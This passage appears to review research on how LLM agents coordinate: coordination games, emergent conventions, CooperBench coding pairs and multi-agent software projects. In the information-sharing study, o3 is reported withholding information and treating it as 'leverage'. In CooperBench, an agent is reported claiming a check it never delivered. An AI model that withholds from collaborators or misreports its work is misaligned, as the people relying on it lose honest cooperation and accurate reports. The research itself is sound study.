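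Across the nine games, with each model again paired with itself, the definition lowered the failure rate in six for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. These counts overstate how much the definition helped. One of the games repeats a version of Cat and Dog for ten rounds, so the players have time to establish a code. Without the definition, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 96 points out of a possible 100 and GPT-5.2 averaged 83. With it, both took the safe option every round and scored exactly 50. Hayler and colleagues count a game as a failure at 49.5 points or below, so the failure rate fell to zero even though both models scored far lower. If we measure miscoordination by the shortfall from the best joint result, the definition made it worse in this game.

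Telling agents not to assume a role is poor advice when one of them has to take one. In a game where two agents must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long, this instruction made Grok 4.1 Fast too cautious. Its failure rate rose from 14% to 30%, as each agent waited for the other to go first. Its average score still improved greatly, because agents lose 1,000 points when the bridge collapses and it collapsed less often.

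Hayler and colleagues also had a language model propose and revise definitions automatically, keeping those that helped independently written programs work together. The best one was about a third as long as the hand-written original and raised Grok 4.1 Fast's scores more. It advises actions that would "still be reasonable under several plausible partner interpretations". Neither version improved scores in the reduced Hanabi, where players have to rely on conventions.

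Aharon and colleagues' most successful prompt takes the opposite approach by giving agents a reason to favour one option. It tells the model that it comes from Nottingham or Amsterdam, that its partner is a person from the same city, and that it should choose what they would both like. On the Amsterdam coordination questions, this raised the Qwen models' score from 1.92 to 2.80 and the Llama models' from 2.24 to 2.59. In Nottingham, the gains were less than 0.2. The prompt brought almost universal agreement on Saturday night, but it didn't help when the options were five North American states and provinces, of which people favoured Florida. It can also lead a model to base its choice on obscure local facts. With high reasoning effort, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978 over 2000 because Nottingham Forest won the football league that year.

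### Conventions that form through contact

Agents that meet repeatedly may not need a rule from their designers to coordinate. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired agents at random from a population of 24 copies of a model. In each meeting, both agents chose one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five meetings, and nobody told it that it belonged to a group. With three of the four models tested, the population had settled on a single letter by about the fifteenth round. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Populations of 200 also reached agreement.

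The agents mostly kept a letter that had just worked and switched after a mismatch. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may just have been repeating training data about such games. They showed the instructions to 14 models, and most recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that this advice would not produce agreement across a population, because different pairs would get stuck on different letters if each kept the first one that worked. The models they questioned also assumed that they were playing against one partner, and could not have learned from the literature which letter would win. Remembered advice is as good as a fresh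 discovery if the only aim is to get agents to coordinate, but it may be less useful in situations that don't resemble a textbook game.

Designers may find it hard to predict which convention a population will adopt. When Flint Ashery and colleagues offered only the letters Q and M, agents with no history chose each about equally often, yet the populations came to favour M. Small differences in how an agent reacted to its first few meetings were enough to produce this preference. Once a convention had formed, the share of agents that had to insist on the other letter before everyone switched ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter.

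Each population consisted of copies of a single model, so the experiment does not show whether different models would converge. The ten-round version of Cat and Dog gives some reason to doubt that they would. Hayler and colleagues found that programs from different models averaged 25 points, half of what they would have earned by taking the safe option every time. One of Grok 4.1 Fast's programs matched signals to answers in the order the prompt listed them, while one of Gemini 3 Pro's used alphabetical order. DeepSeek V3.2 wrote a program that revealed the answer in the first round and afterwards signalled only whether it had changed.

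## Experiments and working systems with agents that can talk

Agents that can write to each other in plain language don't have to guess what a signal means. If they share a goal, one can announce a plan and the other can follow it. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well pairs of coding agents do this. Each of its 652 tasks starts from an open-source software library and gives each agent a different feature to add. The researchers confirmed that the features are compatible by writing a joint solution for every set of features and checking that it passed all the tests. But the features usually touch the same code, and in 77% of tasks the reference solutions conflict if they are simply combined.

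Each agent sees only its own assignment and works on its own copy of the code. It can message its partner at any time but can't see the partner's work. At the end, software merges the two sets of changes and runs the tests for both features, and the pair succeeds only if every test passes.

On CooperBench, pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that did both jobs. The single agent used the same model on the same work, so a lack of coding skill can't explain the gap. Conflicting goals are also an unlikely explanation because, as *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) points out, CooperBench tells its agents that they are teammates and should communicate.

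### Where to edit and what to build

The agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on messages. When Khatua and colleagues turned off messaging, the success rate did not change significantly.

The messages did reduce *merge conflicts*, which occur when software can't combine different changes to the same lines. Pairs that sent a plan in the first turn had conflicts in 29% of runs, compared with 52% for other pairs. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned specific line numbers more often. These are correlations, but they fit the overall fall in conflicts when agents could talk.

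Agents can avoid a merge conflict just by agreeing on who edits which lines, but for the finished program to work, they must also agree on what they are building. In one run, two agents divided up the lines successfully but never discussed which values their code should use, and the result failed the tests. This kind of mistake can happen without either agent lying or breaking a promise, as when one half of a program uses metres and the other uses feet.

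Khatua and colleagues also read through 50 failed runs to find out why the pairs had failed:

- **Expectation (42%).** One agent clearly explained what it was doing, but the other carried on as if that work did not exist. For example, an agent said exactly where it would insert a new function, and its partner then wrote code that took no account of it.
- **Commitment (32%).** An agent did not do what it had promised. One agent promised a check at particular lines and later reported that it was finished, but the check was missing from the merged code.
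- **Communication (26%).** The agents failed to exchange what they needed to know. One asked its partner which of two approaches it preferred and never got an answer.

The largest group of failures poses a problem for the argument that an announcement is enough for agents with the same goal to coordinate. The shared goal gives the listener a reason to believe the speaker, but the listener must also fit its own work to the plan, and the argument assumes this will happen. Khatua and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training may be partly to blame, since developers teach models to distrust claims they can't verify, and an agent can't verify anything on its partner's separate copy.

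On 46 tasks, success fell as teams grew, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. The tasks came from only three sets and were evidently easier than average, so the exact numbers may not generalise. Some decline would be expected if each extra agent added another feature that had to pass. But if features passed independently, the two-agent rate would imply about 57% with three agents and 47% with four, which is a smaller decline than the one observed.

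### Newer models on the same tasks

In May 2026, the benchmark's website, CooperBench (2026), published results for OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 on the full set of tasks:

| Arrangement | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| One agent does both features | 56% |
| Two equal agents | 51% |
| A lead and a member, with a shared task list and scratchpad | 61% |

The gap between one agent and two working as equals is now only five percentage points. The model can't be credited with all of the narrowing, because these pairs could also share code through git, the standard tool for tracking changes to software. In the January experiment, agents had to rely on descriptions of each other's work.

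*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap. On 47 of the tasks, two agents in the benchmark's official peer set-up did worse than a single agent using the same model. *AsynCodeBench* (2026), which tests agents that write parts of the same software at different times, also found a persistent gap between coding alone and coding together.

Du and colleagues excluded 183 of CooperBench's 652 tasks as broken. If nobody could have passed those tasks, the scores above understate what agents can do, but the ratio between the one-agent and two-agent scores stays the same.

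Shared code also created a new way to fail. In 32% of GPT-5.5's equal pairs, both agents ended up with identical code because they copied from each other until only one of the two features was left. Among the pairs that failed, 72% produced code so broken that no tests could run. The failed pairs mostly had trouble putting the pieces together, and much less trouble with the logic of each piece.

### When sharing costs nothing

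Studying a partner's plans takes time, so a programmer may have good reasons not to do it. Yadav and colleagues designed a simpler task in which an agent loses nothing by helping. Ten copies of a model work for 20 rounds. Each copy always has two tasks, and each task needs four pieces of information. A public directory lists who holds each piece. Agents can send as many requests and answers as they like, and they keep any piece they send. All ten are told to maximise the group's total revenue.

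The best policy is to request everything you need, answer every request and submit each task as soon as it is ready. A simple program that did this completed about 204 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that total and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65%. OpenAI's o3 reached 17%, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Across the eight models, all from 2025, the correlation between general ability and performance was close to zero, although eight models are too few to rule out a relationship.

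To separate inability from unwillingness, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, software answered every request truthfully, so the agents only had to ask for the right things and submit their tasks. In the other, software sent all the necessary requests, and the agents had to answer them. The table shows the share of the best possible total:

| Model | No automation | Software answers | Software requests |
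|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 95% | 15% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 92% | 17% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 95% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 89% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 26% | 86% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash seems to have been poor at asking, since it did well once software asked on its behalf. The first three models did well when software shared the information for them, so Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models were withholding it.

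The conclusion fits o3 best. It answered only about 60% of requests, whether they came from agents or from software. Agents wrote private notes before acting, and 39% of o3's notes contained phrases about withholding information or using it as leverage. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although there was nothing to bargain for. An agent that acts this way is not pursuing the group's goal, so its failure is closer to conflict than to miscoordination.

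Withholding does not explain o3-mini's results nearly as well. Without automation, o3-mini answered 95% of requests, so it withheld very little. (The paper's appendix also gives 70% for what appear to be the same runs, presumably calculated another way.) Automating the requests should have made its job easier, but its output fell by two-thirds. The share of requests it answered fell to 77%, and the share of ready tasks it submitted fell from 95% to 61%. Submitting a ready task benefits the agent as well as the group, so even a selfish agent would do it. Meanwhile, messages per run rose from roughly 450 to 820. A more natural explanation is that o3-mini lost track of its work among all the messages. Only 0.1% of its notes contained withholding language, though a search for set phrases can miss an agent that withholds without writing about it.

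GPT-5 mini's results support the same conclusion. When software sent the requests, the model answered 65% of them, up from 45%, but completed half as many tasks. The automated version therefore measures both willingness to share and how well a model handles a full inbox.

Yadav and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first was an explicit protocol for requesting, sending and submitting. The second paid the sender a bonus for each piece shared, worth 10% of a task's value. The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100, while the protocol raised it to 63. This supports the view that o3 was unwilling to share. The protocol helped GPT-5 mini more, doubling its output, while the bonus raised it by 75%. The protocol was also slightly better for o3-mini, increasing its output by 25%, compared with 20% for the bonus. If those two models had mainly been withholding information, we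 would expect the bonus to have helped them more than the protocol did.

A bonus also requires someone who can observe and reward each act of sharing. That is easy in a game with a fixed list of facts, but harder with two programmers, where it is less clear which messages count as useful. The protocol requires only a designer who knows the best policy beforehand.

### Work that divides easily and work that doesn't

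Anthropic set 45 agents to find security flaws, a job that needs little coordination because one agent missing a bug does not affect the others' work. A team of Claude Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws, while independent agents running the same model, each assigned to a particular part of the code, found 21.

These totals are not directly comparable. The team processed 27 million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write), while the independent agents processed only 6.5 million. The independent agents also had to search within the core code, while about half of the team's finds were outside it. Within the core code, the two methods seemed to use about the same resources per flaw. The forum may still have helped the team find different flaws from the independent agents. Agents in the team built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw, and only 12 flaws appeared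 on both lists.

Anthropic's other coordination experiment gave agents work in which each part depends on the rest. Teams of 10 to 80 agents shared a forum and a code repository, and had 12 hours to build an online fantasy game. Agents proposed changes as *pull requests*, which had to be merged to become part of the game. Larger teams merged a smaller share of their pull requests, and the share fell steeply for the two oldest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Teams of 80 agents running these models opened 876 and 980 pull requests and merged few of them. Many conflicted with each other, and the agents abandoned them.

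Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, had agents that merged most of their changes while also working extensively on each other's files. This is some evidence that newer models coordinate better on dependent work. However, every model built bad games, so a high merge rate is weak evidence that a team came close to its best joint result.

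The agents' similarity also caused trouble, as it did for the identical drivers at a crossroads. In an early version of the experiment, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work) with the same name.

How much agents talk depends on how their work is connected, not just how closely. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) compared two kinds of programming task in teams of up to sixteen. When each agent held part of a specification that the team had to piece together, nearly everyone messaged everyone. When each agent owned a few steps in a chain and had to agree with others on how the steps would fit together, messages were much rarer. With sixteen agents in the chain, each had only 0.28 messaging partners on average. The agents could also coordinate through shared files, so a lack of messages doesn't prove a lack of coordination.

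### Leaders, forced reading and enforced rules

Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, encountered many of these problems when it ran large numbers of agents on a single project. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin writes that the company first had agents of equal status claim tasks through a shared file. A lock stopped two agents from claiming the same task, but agents held it too long or forgot to release it, and twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Replacing the lock helped, but agents then avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Cursor next separated planners, which create tasks, from workers, which complete them without coordinating with other workers, and added a judge to decide whether to continue after each cycle. Lin writes that this "solved most of our coordination problems" and let hundreds of agents work together for weeks. Cursor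 published this account of its own product in January 2026 without a controlled comparison, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new roles rather than from the new prompts and models it was also trying.

The CooperBench results for GPT-5.5 are a more controlled test of hierarchy and less favourable to it. The team with a lead beat a single agent by 61% to 56%, but on 50 tasks with different agent software, CooperBench (2026) found 58% against 56%, a difference well within chance. CooperBench also removed the team's other tools one at a time while keeping the lead. Without the shared scratchpad, the team passed 15 of 46 tasks, compared with 31 of 50 for the full team and 27 of 50 for a single agent. Appointing a leader therefore does little good if the agents have nowhere to share their work. The team was also no faster than a single agent, because the lead spent about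 two minutes combining the pieces after the other agent had finished. Cursor tried a separate agent for combining work and dropped it because it caused more delays than it prevented.

Hierarchy also made little difference to the results of Anthropic's game-building teams, whether one agent was named chief executive or the agents were told which teams to form.

A hierarchy may help partly by reducing the need to talk. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), workers that could message anyone wrote mostly to their lead and rarely to each other. Access to messaging made no difference to teams using the stronger Sol model, but it lowered the scores of teams using the weaker Luna model by 7 points. About half of Luna's messages never arrived, usually because it entered the wrong address. This is a basic competence failure that a better model should fix.

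In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied teams in which each agent serves a different user, so the agents' goals overlap but are not identical. In one setting, agents working for different researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Adding a leader with no jobs of its own improved results at every team size, apparently because nobody had been setting priorities. In another setting, agents placed a group food order or booked a trip, and one user had a particular request. A leader hardly helped there. In reruns of failed attempts with Claude Opus 5, the group honoured the request 46% of the time with no change and 47% of the time when only a leader could check out. The agent that checked out had usually been sent the request but often had not read it yet. Software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the figure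 to 73%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the same block raised it from 30% to 62%. Agents with identical goals could just as easily act before reading their messages, so this remedy may work for them too.

Forced reading ensures that an agent has seen a plan, but not that it will keep its own promises. To address this, Khatua and colleagues propose *checkable commitments*. For example, an agent would paste the exact definition of the function it is going to write, or name the exact place where it will insert its code. Its partner would then have something definite to build on, and a test could later check whether the agent kept its word. The researchers observed similar behaviour in some successful runs but did not test it as a remedy.

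Du and colleagues built Relic, a system that uses software to enforce agents' agreements. Agents that keep running into the same problem can propose a rule, such as requiring a review whenever someone changes code that others rely on. Once the team adopts the rule, Relic assigns a reviewer and can block a change that lacks the required evidence. To test whether enforcement matters, Du and colleagues gave rules from earlier projects to new agents on a new project. The software these agents wrote behaved correctly in 25% of checks with no inherited rules, 35% when the agents could read the rules and 41% when Relic also enforced them, so most of the gain came from reading the rules.

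Of the 47 CooperBench tasks where two ordinary agents did worse than one, a pair using Relic passed 28 and a single agent passed 26.
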